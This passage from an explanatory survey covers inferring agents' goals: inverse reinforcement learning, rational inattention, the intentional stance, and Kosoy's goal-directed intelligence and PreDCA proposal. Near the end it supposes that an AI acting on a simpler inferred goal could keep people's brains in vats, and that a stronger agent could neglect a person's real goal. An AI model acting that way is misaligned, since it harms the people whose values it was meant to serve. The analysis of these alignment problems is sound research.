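All three make the behaviour optimal, and only the penalty distinguishes them. Preferring explanations with a larger margin is sensible, but nothing in the behaviour supports that preference. For practical reasons, Choi and Kim add up the gaps to all the other actions, since measuring only the gap to the next-best action can fail when several policies are optimal.

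Usually the observer has only some sample paths. In that case, Ng and Russell describe the reward as a weighted sum of known features and estimate the agent's total reward from its paths. Their algorithm starts with a random policy for comparison and picks weights under which the agent earns more reward than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the comparison policies, and repeats these steps until the best policy is barely better than the agent. If the agent does worse than a comparison policy, the shortfall counts double when the algorithm picks weights, a factor Ng and Russell chose by rule of thumb.

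### Feasible sets and imperfect demonstrators

Another response to the ambiguity is to keep the whole feasible reward set and study what narrows it. Kim and colleagues use a method that gives each demonstrator an allowance for error. They describe behaviour by its occupancy, which is the share of its time that the agent spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The agent's total reward is then the sum of the rewards for each state and action, each multiplied by its share. They require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, which excludes a reward that is zero everywhere, but not one that has the same positive value everywhere.

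The method can check that a demonstrator's total reward is within ε of the best possible without listing every rival policy. It uses an upper bound v(s) on the total discounted reward any agent could get from state s onward. The bound is valid if, for every state and action, v(s) is at least the reward for the action plus the discounted bound at the next state. A reward function is accepted if some valid bound is within ε of the demonstrator's own total, on average over the starting states. These constraints are also linear. Each further demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of accepted reward functions can shrink but not grow.

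A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if it spends enough of its time on state-action pairs that are new to the data. If that share of its time is α and the data so far cover n pairs, an allowance below α/n is enough to guarantee this. With α = 0.3 and n = 100, the allowance would have to be under 0.003. That is less strict than it looks, because the rewards sum to 1, so most of them are tiny.

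Kim and colleagues also show that the reward function can be recovered even if nobody demonstrates the task well, provided that each wrong reward function makes at least one demonstrator look worse than that demonstrator's allowance permits. They tested this on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. They scored each recovered reward function by how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best total reward possible under it, so zero is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high reward to what demonstrators do often, and most of them walked past most of the portals.

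They repeated the comparison with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It learned to judge calls to five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each knew one tool. After training on all five, it rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy version did so 32 per cent of the time on average, worse than the 50 per cent a constant reward would get.

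These demonstrators suit the method unusually well because each is reliable on one part of the task and together they cover all of it. If all the demonstrators were unreliable on the same part, intersecting their constraints wouldn't reveal it. When the right allowances are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the result performs. They still need a rule for choosing one reward from the set, and they pick the one that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy.

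### When the agent economises on attention

The methods so far assume that the agent knows its situation and that only its goals are unknown to the observer. Choi and Kim extend the search to POMDPs, where the agent has only partial information about its situation, but they assume that the observer knows what the agent can sense. The computation is much harder because even finding an optimal plan is hard in a POMDP, so they use approximations.

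In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) model an agent that chooses how much to learn about its situation before acting. Attention has a cost that the observer can't see, so an apparent mistake may be rational if avoiding it would have taken more attention than it was worth. To test whether behaviour fits this model, the observer needs to know how often the agent takes each action in each state of the world, over several decision problems. In the basic version, the observer also knows the payoffs and the agent's initial beliefs.

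The first condition, "no improving action switches", concerns how the agent uses what it has learned. For each action the agent takes, the observer can use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each state given that action. The action must be the best one for those probabilities.

Their second condition, "no improving attention cycles", concerns how much the agent learned in each problem. Suppose two states are equally likely. In the first problem, action a yields 10 in state 1, action b yields 20 in state 2, and each yields nothing in the other state. The agent picks the rewarded action two thirds of the time in either state. In the second problem, b is replaced by an action c that yields only 10 in state 2, and the agent is right three quarters of the time.

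The agent's choices in each problem, taken separately, meet the first condition. In the first problem, for example, state 1 has a probability of 2/3 when the agent chooses a, so a and b are both worth 6⅔ and a is no mistake. But the agent looked harder when less was at stake. It earned 10 on average in the first problem and 7½ in the second, a total of 17½. If it had swapped its levels of attention, it would have earned 11¼ and 6⅔, a total of 17 11/12. The swap uses the same two levels of attention, so the total cost of attention stays the same, and no such cost can justify the agent's behaviour.

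Caplin and Dean prove that the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. If both hold, some cost of attention makes all the choices optimal. Requiring more informative attention to cost more rules out no further data, just as requiring a well-behaved utility function rules out none in Afriat's theorem. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy show that the second condition is a special case of GARP, with ways of paying attention in place of bundles of goods and "more informative" in place of "more of everything".

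Data that pass the test give only a range for the cost of attention. If the agent in the example had been right three quarters of the time in the first problem and two thirds of the time in the second, its choices would pass. The extra attention would have been worth 1.25 in the first problem, where the agent used it, and 0.83 in the second, where it didn't, so the cost of that attention must lie between 0.83 and 1.25.

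In Caplin and Dean's experiments, people learned more when the rewards were higher, and concentrated on the distinctions that mattered most. The results fit the model in simple cases and clearly contradict theories in which people learn the same amount whatever the incentive.

### The corridor as a search

In the corridor, for which beliefs and desires is it optimal to step right, find shop B shut and turn back towards shop A?

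As before, A is worth 5 and each step costs 1, so going straight to A is worth 3. Let B be worth w if it is open, and let q be the agent's initial probability that it is. Checking B first is then worth

−1 + q(w − 1) + (1 − q)(5 − 3) = 1 + q(w − 3).

With q = 0.5 and w = 10, checking is worth 4.5, so the step right is optimal. In general it is optimal whenever

q(w − 3) ≥ 2, or equivalently w ≥ 3 + 2/q.

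Turning back adds no further condition, since walking on to a shut shop would only waste steps. If the agent thinks B is 50 per cent likely to be open, B must be worth at least 7; at 10 per cent, it must be worth at least 23. If B is worth 10, the agent must think B is at least 29 per cent likely to be open.

The search has no upper limit on w, so infinitely many candidates survive. For any q below 1, the threshold 3 + 2/q is above 5, so in every surviving candidate the agent prefers an open B to A. This conclusion needs no prior, but it does assume that A is worth 5, each step subtracts 1 from the payoff and the agent is optimal. In fact, only the difference in value between the two shops matters, as long as A is worth walking back for.

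Another observation can narrow the set. Suppose that on another day, with the same opinion of B's chances, the agent starts in cell 1 and goes straight to A. From there A is worth 4, and checking B is worth q(w − 3). The agent's choice implies that q(w − 3) is at most 4, so given both days it must lie between 2 and 4. If q is 0.5, w is between 7 and 11. More such days would narrow the range, but a weaker belief in B's chances (a lower q) could still be offset by a stronger desire for B (a higher w). Reward shaping, which adjusts the rewards without ever changing the best action, creates further ambiguity.

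Finding survivors is not much of an achievement here. With B visibly shut from cell 3, two of the four possible pairs of first steps (left twice, and right then left) are optimal for some q and w, so an agent that tossed a coin for each step would pass half the time. Survivors would be even easier to find if the observer could also vary the environment the agent believes it is in.

### A set and a posterior compared

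Inverse planning can use the same candidates. The table covers three values of q and three of w, with equal priors and a Boltzmann planner (β = 1). Each entry gives the result of the exact search, followed by the posterior probability.

| Chance that B is open | B worth 6 | B worth 10 | B worth 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | rejected, 0.04 | rejected, 0.07 | kept, 0.11 |
| 0.5 | rejected, 0.06 | kept, 0.14 | kept, 0.16 |
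| 0.75 | kept, 0.09 | kept, 0.16 | kept, 0.17 |

The three rejected candidates share a posterior probability of 0.17. For the one with q = 0.25 and w = 10, stepping right loses only a quarter of a point, so a noisy agent would often do it. If the observer doubts that the agent is perfect, the posterior is the more reasonable answer. Allowing a loss of a quarter of a point would also keep this candidate, but someone would have to choose that allowance, just as someone chose β.

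Searching for goals that make the behaviour optimal has an advantage over inverse planning when we are unsure of the list of candidate goals. The search tests each goal separately, so adding a tenth candidate would not change the results for the other nine. In inverse planning, it would change all nine probabilities, because the probabilities of all the candidates must sum to one.

The posterior is more useful for prediction. Suppose the observer wants to predict the agent's first step from cell 1, given that it hasn't changed its mind about B. Three of the six survivors would step right and three would step left, so the search doesn't favour either direction. Averaging over the posterior gives the step right a probability of 0.53. That is a weak forecast, but the observer can act on it and improve it after seeing more steps.

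The noise in the posterior may reflect motives the observer can't see rather than mistakes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to a model that economists call dynamic discrete choice. In that model the agent always takes the best action, but each action also brings a small private gain or loss that the observer can't see and that changes from one step to the next. If these shocks follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices follow the same exponential formula. An agent that steps to the right, against its apparent interest, may have slipped or had a passing reason to go that way. The two models give every sequence of states and actions the same probability, so an observer can't distinguish them with any amount of such data.

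## Can any system be interpreted as a rational agent?

In the corridor example, the observer could vary only the value of shop B and the agent's opinion of its chances. If the observer can instead attribute any goal and any beliefs about the world, almost every system counts as rational. A program that paces up and down the corridor forever is perfectly rational for some goal and some beliefs, and so is an object that does nothing, such as a doorstop.

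Researchers studying "as-if agency", inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, try to specify which attributions of agency are possible. McGregor and colleagues aim to work out what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, while staying neutral on whether it is one. Researchers have long disagreed about whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents, and now have similar disputes about language models. Even a sceptic can ask in what sense a thermostat behaves as though it wanted the room to be warm. This work is a search for models that make a system's behaviour rational, with very few limits on the candidate models.

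### Reading beliefs into a machine

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts with machines that receive inputs but do not act. A machine has a set of internal states and a rule, possibly random, for changing state after each input. To interpret it, an observer supplies a model of how some hidden feature of the world produces the inputs, and an interpretation map that assigns each internal state a belief about that feature. The interpretation is consistent if, after each input, the belief assigned to the machine's new state is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from the previous belief and that input.

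One example is a counter that goes up by 1 for heads and down by 1 for tails. Suppose someone is tossing one of two coins, the first of which lands heads three quarters of the time and the second one quarter. Each head triples the odds that it is the first coin and each tail divides them by three, so an observer can read a count of k as odds of 3ᵏ to 1. The counter tracks the posterior exactly, although it only adds and subtracts. A count of 0 stands for a probability of 0.5, a count of 1 for 0.75 and a count of 2 for 0.9.

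The counter would do this just as well if one coin landed heads nine tenths of the time and the other one tenth, and a count of 2 would then stand for a probability of 0.988. Nothing inside the counter gives us a reason to prefer either interpretation. Virgo and colleagues accept this, but they leave open the possibility that wider facts, such as what the machine's designer intended, could decide between interpretations.

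Consistency rules out some maps from states to beliefs. Suppose a machine is so noisy that any input can move it from any state to any other. After an input that the model allows, only one posterior is correct, so all the states the machine might move to must be assigned the same belief. This machine might move to any state, so all its states must be assigned the same belief. It therefore has only trivial interpretations, in which it never learns anything. Every machine has at least one trivial interpretation, because the observer can always choose a model with nothing to learn.

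### Adding goals and actions

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the idea to machines that act. The observer now attributes a whole POMDP, with hidden states, rewards, and rules for how the machine's outputs affect the world and how the world produces its inputs. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

- the beliefs assigned to the internal states update by Bayes' rule, taking the machine's own outputs into account;
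- in every state, the output is the action that an optimal policy would choose for the belief assigned to that state.

Dennett recommends the intentional stance when it predicts well. Biehl and Virgo ask only whether attributing beliefs and goals to a machine is consistent with how the machine works, which they assume the observer knows.

For a small example, we can take a three-state machine from the 2021 paper and give it outputs.

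| State | Output | Next state after input a | Next state after input b | Attributed belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | wait | L | R | A or B is open, 0.5 each |
| L | go left | L | U | A is open |
| R | go right | U | R | B is open |

In the attributed POMDP, exactly one of two shops is open, and which one never changes. Shop A is on the left and shop B is on the right. The machine receives input a at every step if A is open, and input b if B is open. Heading for the open shop gives a reward of 1, heading for the shut one gives −2, and waiting gives 0. In state U, guessing has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so waiting is optimal. Once an input reveals which shop is open, heading there is optimal. Input b has probability zero in state L under the model, so Bayes' rule does not determine the belief that should follow it, and the machine's return to U violates no condition.

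The same machine can also be interpreted as having the opposite beliefs and the opposite goal. In this interpretation, input a arrives when B is open, and heading for the shut shop earns 1 while heading for the open one earns −2. State L then stands for certainty that B is open, and going left, towards the shut shop, is optimal. No reward signal could settle which interpretation is correct, because the rewards are part of the interpretation and the machine never receives them.

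Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs attributed to a machine to be consistent, but they need not be correct, so a machine may act optimally for an imagined world and do badly in the real one. They contrast this with the original literature on the free energy principle, a theory of brains and other self-maintaining systems. That literature derives a system's model from its actual environment.

Their own example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1, representing the probability of one of two hidden states. They built it from a POMDP that Edward Sondik had solved. The output changes when the number crosses 0.1188, and the transitions match Bayes' rule. For instance, the first of the two inputs moves the machine from 0 to 0.25, which is the posterior in Sondik's problem.

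The definition excludes less than this careful construction suggests. Any machine that has a finite number of inputs and never changes state at random solves at least one POMDP, though a trivial one. To construct it, let the hidden world be an exact copy of the machine that changes state in step with it, and let all inputs be equally likely. Each internal state can then stand for certainty that the copy is in the same state, and that certainty remains correct after every input. Let the reward be 1 for the output the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other. The outputs don't affect the copy, so the machine's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour.

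### Goals from outward behaviour alone

McGregor and colleagues use only the system's policy, not its internal states. They define the policy over every possible history of actions and sensor values.

The observer attributes to the agent a *teleo-environment*, an imagined world that responds to each action with a sensor value and may also produce a success signal at any step. The agent cannot see this signal. Its attributed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. If the agent's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the observer may say that the agent believes it is in that world and is trying to succeed there. The belief and the goal are attributed together and are hard to separate.

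Every policy is optimal for at least one teleo-environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) defines a "doom" environment in which success never occurs. Every policy has zero chance of success there, so every policy is optimal. Doom is analogous to the reward function that is zero everywhere.

A stricter observer might demand a teleo-environment for which the policy is the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues say that such a teleo-environment *specifies* the policy, and they prove that a policy has a teleo-environment that specifies it if and only if the policy is deterministic.

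A policy that sometimes chooses at random is never the only optimal policy. It is a mixture of other policies, so its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs, and at least one of them must do at least as well as that average.

For any deterministic policy, one can construct a world that tests whether an agent follows it. The sensor values are random and all equally likely. As long as the agent follows the policy, each step brings success with probability 3/4. The first deviation sends the agent to a "doom" state, from which it cannot succeed. An agent that always follows the policy therefore succeeds with probability 1. Any other agent succeeds with probability less than 1, because it deviates after some history, which may occur before it has succeeded.

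Suppose there are two possible sensor values, and an agent departs from the policy only in its third action, after one particular pair of values. That pair comes up a quarter of the time, and the first three steps all pass without success one time in 64. The agent therefore has a 1 in 256 chance of never succeeding, which is enough to make it worse than the policy. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4. If success were certain at the first step, later actions would not matter, and the policy would not be the only optimal one.

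The program that paces the corridor can be interpreted as a rational agent because it is deterministic. It behaves like an agent convinced that any other step would be disastrous.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives a similar construction for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over a weighted mixture of computable environments. A "dogmatic prior" puts most of the weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever after any departure from a chosen policy. AIXI then follows that policy as long as its expected future reward stays above some small threshold. The prior still includes every environment in the original mixture, so even an agent that considers all of them can act on an arbitrary dogmatic belief.

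### Value-laden filtering

An attribution is more useful if it still holds as the agent learns, and McGregor and colleagues prove that it can. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after some actions and sensor values the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it also assumes the agent has not yet succeeded, even though the agent can't see the success signal and may have succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this procedure *value-laden filtering*.

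They explain the extra assumption with an example. At the first step, an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. The agent can't distinguish X from Y with its sensors. To succeed from then on, it must take action A in X and action B in Y.

The optimal choice is B, even though the agent is probably in X, because in X it has already succeeded and has nothing more to gain. If the right action always works, choosing B gives a total chance of success of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, while choosing A leaves it at 0.9. An observer who updated by Bayes' rule on the sensor values alone would think X nine times as likely as Y, expect A, and take B to be a mistake. An observer using value-laden filtering assumes that the agent has not yet succeeded, and so attributes to it the belief that it is in Y.

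The observer can also change the attributed world so that success can happen only once, which leaves every policy's chance of success unchanged. The ordinary Bayes' rule then works too, and the attributed belief is that the agent is probably in X, where nothing it does matters. So one observer can say that the agent is sure it is in Y, and another that it thinks Y is unlikely but cares only about what happens there. No observation of the agent's behaviour could favour either description.

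### The absent-minded driver

Real agents have limited memories, so their behaviour may be the best they can manage without being the best possible. McGregor and colleagues represent such limits by comparing a policy only with others in a restricted class. Some of their results no longer hold under this restriction, as they show with a version of the absent-minded driver, a classic problem in decision theory.

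A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to take the second one, but has no memory and so can't tell how many have gone by. The driver's policy can only set the probability p of driving on at each exit. The driver succeeds by driving on once and then leaving, which has probability p(1 − p). This is zero if the driver always does the same thing (p = 0 or p = 1) and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2.

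Tossing a fair coin at every exit is therefore the only optimal memoryless policy. A random policy can be uniquely optimal if the agent cannot carry out the deterministic policies that would beat it.

But the attributed beliefs no longer update properly. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated teleo-environment is one in which the next exit is the right one. A driver who believed this would leave with probability close to 1, yet the actual driver still leaves only half the time. An observer can therefore attribute the original problem to the driver, but not the updated belief.

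Value-laden filtering is guaranteed to work if an agent can change what it does after one history without changing what it does after any other. Limits on memory usually prevent this. The driver can't become more willing to leave at the second exit without also becoming more willing to leave at the first.

### What optimality cannot tell us

The theorem on deterministic policies implies that agents cannot be detected just by looking for behaviour that is optimal for some goal. Requiring the behaviour to be the unique optimum does divide systems into two groups, but it counts a clock as an agent and excludes an animal whose choices are slightly random. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of "no-go theorem" and present it as a challenge to tests that would distinguish agents from mere devices by their behaviour. Such a test needs a further criterion, such as how well a goal predicts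 what the system will do.

The problem remains even when an observer can see a system's internal states and real surroundings. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) study systems that keep something within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Suppose that in normal operation the room is always between 19 and 22 degrees when the heater is on, and between 21 and 25 when it is off. An observer can then interpret each heater state as a belief that the temperature is in the corresponding range. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every possibility that the old one leaves open. The paper proves that a system regulates successfully exactly when an observer can interpret it as holding such beliefs about its environment, according to which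 its goal is always met. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) had already linked such interpretations to the internal models of control theory.

The theorem applies to a doorstop because it regulates a door, but a doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. A detective's beliefs, however, would change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues conclude that models can be more or less trivial, and that many systems fall between the doorstop and the detective. They mention numerical measures for comparing interpretations as a possible next step, but don't supply any.

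McGregor and colleagues regard the abundance of interpretations as a strength. They see both whether to take the intentional stance and how to apply it as choices. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand what attributing a mind involves, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what a particular agent is after. To describe the world that tests a policy, the observer must already know the whole policy, so the attribution predicts nothing new, as when Dennett attributes to a lectern the desire to stay where it is. If the observer has seen only part of the behaviour, there is a different test world for every way the agent might continue.

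*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also holds that several interpretations can be equally valid, but only if each yields successful predictions in its own context. The test worlds don't meet that condition. McGregor and colleagues would probably agree, since they doubt that such attributions are ever much use for explaining a real agent. They acknowledge that their framework can't be used to determine which of the permitted attributions is better or more natural. They also acknowledge that it therefore omits a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what agents can compute.

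They also compare their approach with IRL, which normally takes the environment as known. IRL is already underdetermined and requires a lot of computation, so they expect that searching over environments as well would be infeasible in practice. They therefore study only the abstract properties of such a search.

Even in a known MDP, a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state, and 0 for anything else, makes any deterministic policy uniquely optimal, so knowing the environment is not enough to make optimality informative. The search in the corridor could find nothing that fit only because its list of goals was short. An observer who allows every goal needs another way to disfavour contrived ones, such as a penalty for complexity.

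## How can contrived goals be ruled out?

A contrived utility function that rewards an agent for doing exactly what it does makes any behaviour optimal, even that of a creature that only twitches. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against a common argument that a highly capable AI must pursue goals. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with, three pennies poorer. An agent that avoids every such loss acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and some readers concluded from this that a highly capable AI must have goals.

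Shah replied that maximising a utility function can't be what makes an agent goal-directed, because every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is directed at a goal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that Shah wasn't the first to observe that every behaviour maximises some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the reasoning but replies that what matters is whether maximising a utility function is a good model of the system. Calling a list of everything a system did its "goal" doesn't make the list a better model.

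One remedy is to allow only goals about the state of the world, not the agent's own actions. But this also excludes some ordinary goals, such as winning a race without cheating, which depends on how the runner acts as well as on who finishes first.

### Goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, allows goals of any kind but penalises them for complexity. The description complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Kosoy compares the complexity of the goal with that of the behaviour it has to explain. A fixed limit on K would be arbitrary, because K depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most some constant, but that constant could be larger than the limit.

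A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g.

The prior ζ represents the beliefs about the world that the observer attributes to the agent. The term D, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows the more ζ underweights worlds that are possible under a standard prior, ζ₀. For ζ₀, Kosoy uses the Solomonoff prior, which includes every computable world and gives more weight to simpler ones.

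Suppose the goal and the beliefs together take 60 bits to describe. The agent's policy takes 500 bits, but the simplest policy that does at least as well takes 300. The agent then scores 300 − 60 = 240 for this goal. The extra 200 bits in its policy don't count, so an agent can't raise its score by having a needlessly complicated policy.

The contrived utility function fails because it has to contain the policy. If the policy takes 500 bits, a function that rewards exactly what the policy does also takes about 500. The policy does as well as itself, so the definition requires that 500 ≥ 500 + g, and g is about zero. Kosoy argues that a good explanation has to be much shorter than the behaviour, which rules out the contrived function even if it is only a thin wrapper that adds hardly any complexity to the policy.

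Very simple behaviour also scores about zero. Dennett's lectern and the program that paces the corridor each take only a few bits to describe, so no goal could be much simpler than the behaviour.

The penalty on beliefs is meant to stop observers from explaining any policy by attributing a belief that every departure from it leads to doom. An agent that is certain of this gives no weight to any other world, so D is infinite. But if the agent only strongly suspects it, giving half its belief to the doom world and half to ζ₀, D is at most 1 bit, however complicated the policy. The definition may therefore also need a penalty for the complexity of any world that the prior adds.

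### Short programs that run for ever

Kosoy at first thought that description complexity alone could never give a high score. "The best policy for U and ζ" describes that policy, so the policy should need only a few more bits than U and ζ do. For example, a program that plays perfect chess can be very short, since it needs only the rules and a search through every possible game, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move.

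Kosoy's bounded version therefore counts computing time and memory, as well as program length, towards complexity. It includes the resources an agent uses when it acts and those used to prepare it, for instance in training. Time counts logarithmically, so searching through every string of n bits adds about as much complexity as writing n bits into the program. This makes playing perfect chess highly complex, while the goal of winning remains simple.

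Kosoy later noticed that the version with K alone works too. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so the best policy for that prior may have a short description but no short program. Changing the programming language changes the scores only by a constant. No program can get an infinite score, because it would have to outperform every program, including itself.

### From a score to a probability

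An observer who knows that a policy is goal-directed still wants to know which goal it has. Kosoy gave a rule for this in a proposal called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, describes it as a protocol for an AI that works out who created it, infers that person's utility function from what they did before the AI existed, and then pursues it. The rule is

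P(U) ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well as the agent's under U).

A goal's probability halves with each extra bit in its description, and doubles each time the chance that a random policy does as well as the agent halves. The goal's score in bits is therefore −log₂ of that chance, which measures the agent's competence at the goal, minus K(U), the length of the goal's description.

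Suppose an agent makes ten choices between left and right, so it has 1,024 possible policies, all equally likely. Only the agent's own policy satisfies the goal "do exactly this", so that goal gains 10 bits. But picking one policy out of 1,024 also takes 10 bits, so the net gain is zero. Now take a goal that takes 3 bits to describe and for which the agent's policy is one of the best four, all equally good. A random policy does as well 4 times in 1,024, or once in 256, so this goal gains 8 bits, for a net gain of 5. The table adds a goal of complete indifference, which is assumed to take 1 bit to describe.

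| Goal | Policies that do as well | Gain | Cost | Net | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do exactly this | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.03 |
| The 3-bit goal | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Indifference | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |

The 3-bit goal is 32 times as probable as "do exactly this", although it fits the behaviour less closely. The rule also counts against indifference, which an exact search can never rule out.

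In Soto's example, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a varied basket. The goal of picking those four things in that order fits her choices perfectly, but "pick red things" is much shorter and explains them more naturally.

The rule is less effective against goals that are only partly contrived. Suppose we add to the 3-bit goal a preference for the agent's own policy over the other three of the best four policies. Specifying one policy out of four takes 2 more bits, but the gain also rises by 2 bits, from 8 to 10. The net score is still 5, and the only penalty for the embellishment is the few bits needed to join the two parts together.

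### Competence as a likelihood

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) adapts Kosoy's proposal to an AI that learns a model of the world, and interprets the rule as Bayesian inference. The prior on a utility function U is 2^−K(U), and the likelihood rises exponentially with the agent's competence, because the observer expects the agent to be good at getting what it wants.

This rule combines the rationalising search with inverse planning. As in the search, a goal scores well if few policies would achieve it as well as the agent's does. As in inverse planning, every goal gets a probability, and a mistake by the agent lowers a goal's probability without ruling it out. *Finding Goals in the World Model* argues that this lets the rule handle irrational people, since lower competence usually explains their errors better than a utility function full of odd exceptions.

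Competence depends only on how the agent's policy ranks against others, so unlike the Boltzmann planner's β, it doesn't depend on the units of reward. But it also ignores the size of a loss. A policy that ranks fifth gets the same score whether it is slightly worse than the fourth or disastrous.

The formula only approximates a likelihood, because the probabilities of all the policies should add up to 1 for each goal, and here they may not. With 1,024 equally likely policies, the total is 1 for complete indifference and about 7.5 for a goal that ranks every policy without ties. Correcting for this would change a goal's score by less than 3 bits, which could matter in the small example but not when scores run to hundreds of bits.

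The relative weight of competence and simplicity matters more. *Finding Goals in the World Model* says that equal weights will probably not be right and suggests finding better ones by testing the method on simple agents. If each bit of competence counts w times, the 3-bit goal scores 8w − 3 and "do exactly this" scores 10w − 10, so the contrived goal scores higher when w is above 3.5. Choosing w therefore raises much of the same problem as choosing β.

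### What counts as a random policy?

The example treated all policies as equally likely, but over a longer period this assumption no longer rules out the contrived goal. Suppose an agent runs a program of 1,000 bits and makes 5,000 choices between left and right. If every sequence of choices is equally likely, the goal "act exactly as this program does" gains 5,000 bits and loses about 1,000 for the length of its description, for a net score of about 4,000. Suppose the agent's real goal takes 50 bits to describe, and one random sequence in 2^3,000 serves it as well as the agent does. That goal gains 3,000 bits, so its net score is only 2,950. Watching the agent for longer makes the problem worse, because the contrived goal gains a bit with every choice while its description stays the same length.

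Kosoy's remedy is to make simple policies more likely, giving a policy with an n-bit program a probability of about 2^−n. A random policy then matches the agent's exactly with a probability of about 2^−1,000. The contrived goal gains 1,000 bits but has a penalty of 1,000, so its net score is zero. If the simplest policy that serves the real goal equally well has a 700-bit program, the real goal gains about 700 bits and has a penalty of 50, for a net score of 650. With this prior, the net score is roughly the goal-directed intelligence defined above, without the penalty for beliefs.

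### Computing the answer

No program can compute K for every object, so any practical version of the rule needs approximations. One option is to choose a language for describing goals and count the bits. The constant that theorists ignore then becomes important. If the 3-bit goal took 9 bits in the chosen language, its net score would be −1, and "do exactly this" would score higher.

Estimating competence is difficult too. If only one policy in 2^100 does as well as a person's, an observer who draws policies at random will need about 10^30 draws to find one. *Finding Goals in the World Model* implements a simple example, but with very small sets of utility functions, policies and environments.

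The observer also has to know what the person would do in situations that never arose. *Finding Goals in the World Model* expresses the hope that an AI could work this out from everything it has learned about people, including psychology and neuroscience. It leaves open which situations should count. If the test uses the AI's current beliefs about the world, it might start every trial at a moment when the person is about to die, and reveal little about their competence. A prior that favours simple worlds would mostly reward policies that do well in extremely simple, unrealistic worlds.

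### Simple goals that fit too well

A penalty for complexity can also favour the wrong goal. Suppose a person wants others to be happy, in a sense that includes friendship, achievement and contact with reality. A simpler goal would be to produce certain chemical states in people's brains. In ordinary life the same actions serve both goals about equally well, so the penalty makes the simpler goal more probable, by a factor of about a million if its description is 20 bits shorter. The difference would matter once an AI acted on the simpler goal, because keeping brains in vats might produce those chemical states more reliably than friendship does.

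Soto expects simplicity to help here, arguing that a utility function that includes a person's biases and shortcomings is more complex than one that contains only their values. This may be true of biases, but the simplest goal that fits someone's behaviour may leave out some of what they care about as well as their mistakes.

Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals, opposing Armstrong's view that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. The formal version covers any goal and beliefs of finite complexity and any small margin ε. If an agent scores highly enough on that goal and on a rival one, the best policy for the rival should come within ε of the best possible result for the original. The two utility functions could still differ, but an AI could safely act on either. In the later discussion, Kosoy wrote that the formal statement was probably false,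 though some other version might hold.

The conjecture might fail when computing time is penalised. A rival goal could match the original except that it values the factors of one enormous number above everything else. A short rule can specify the number, so the rival is hardly more complex. An agent that can't factorise the number appears about equally competent at both goals, but a more powerful agent pursuing the rival might find the factors and neglect the original goal entirely. Similarly, the two kinds of happiness differ in practice only for an agent with abilities that the person doesn't have.

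Kosoy accepts that the utility function may be somewhat ambiguous for any agent with a finite score and suggests settling the ambiguity arbitrarily or in a way that avoids risk. An arbitrary choice would be harmless if the remaining candidates recommended similar actions, but the conjecture that was supposed to guarantee this has failed.

### Finding the right agent

So far the observer has known whose behaviour to explain. An AI following PreDCA would have to find that person in its model of the world by looking for programs that are very competent at some simple goal. *Finding Goals in the World Model* warns that this search might find chess programs, evolution and thermometers, and that some of these might score higher than people.

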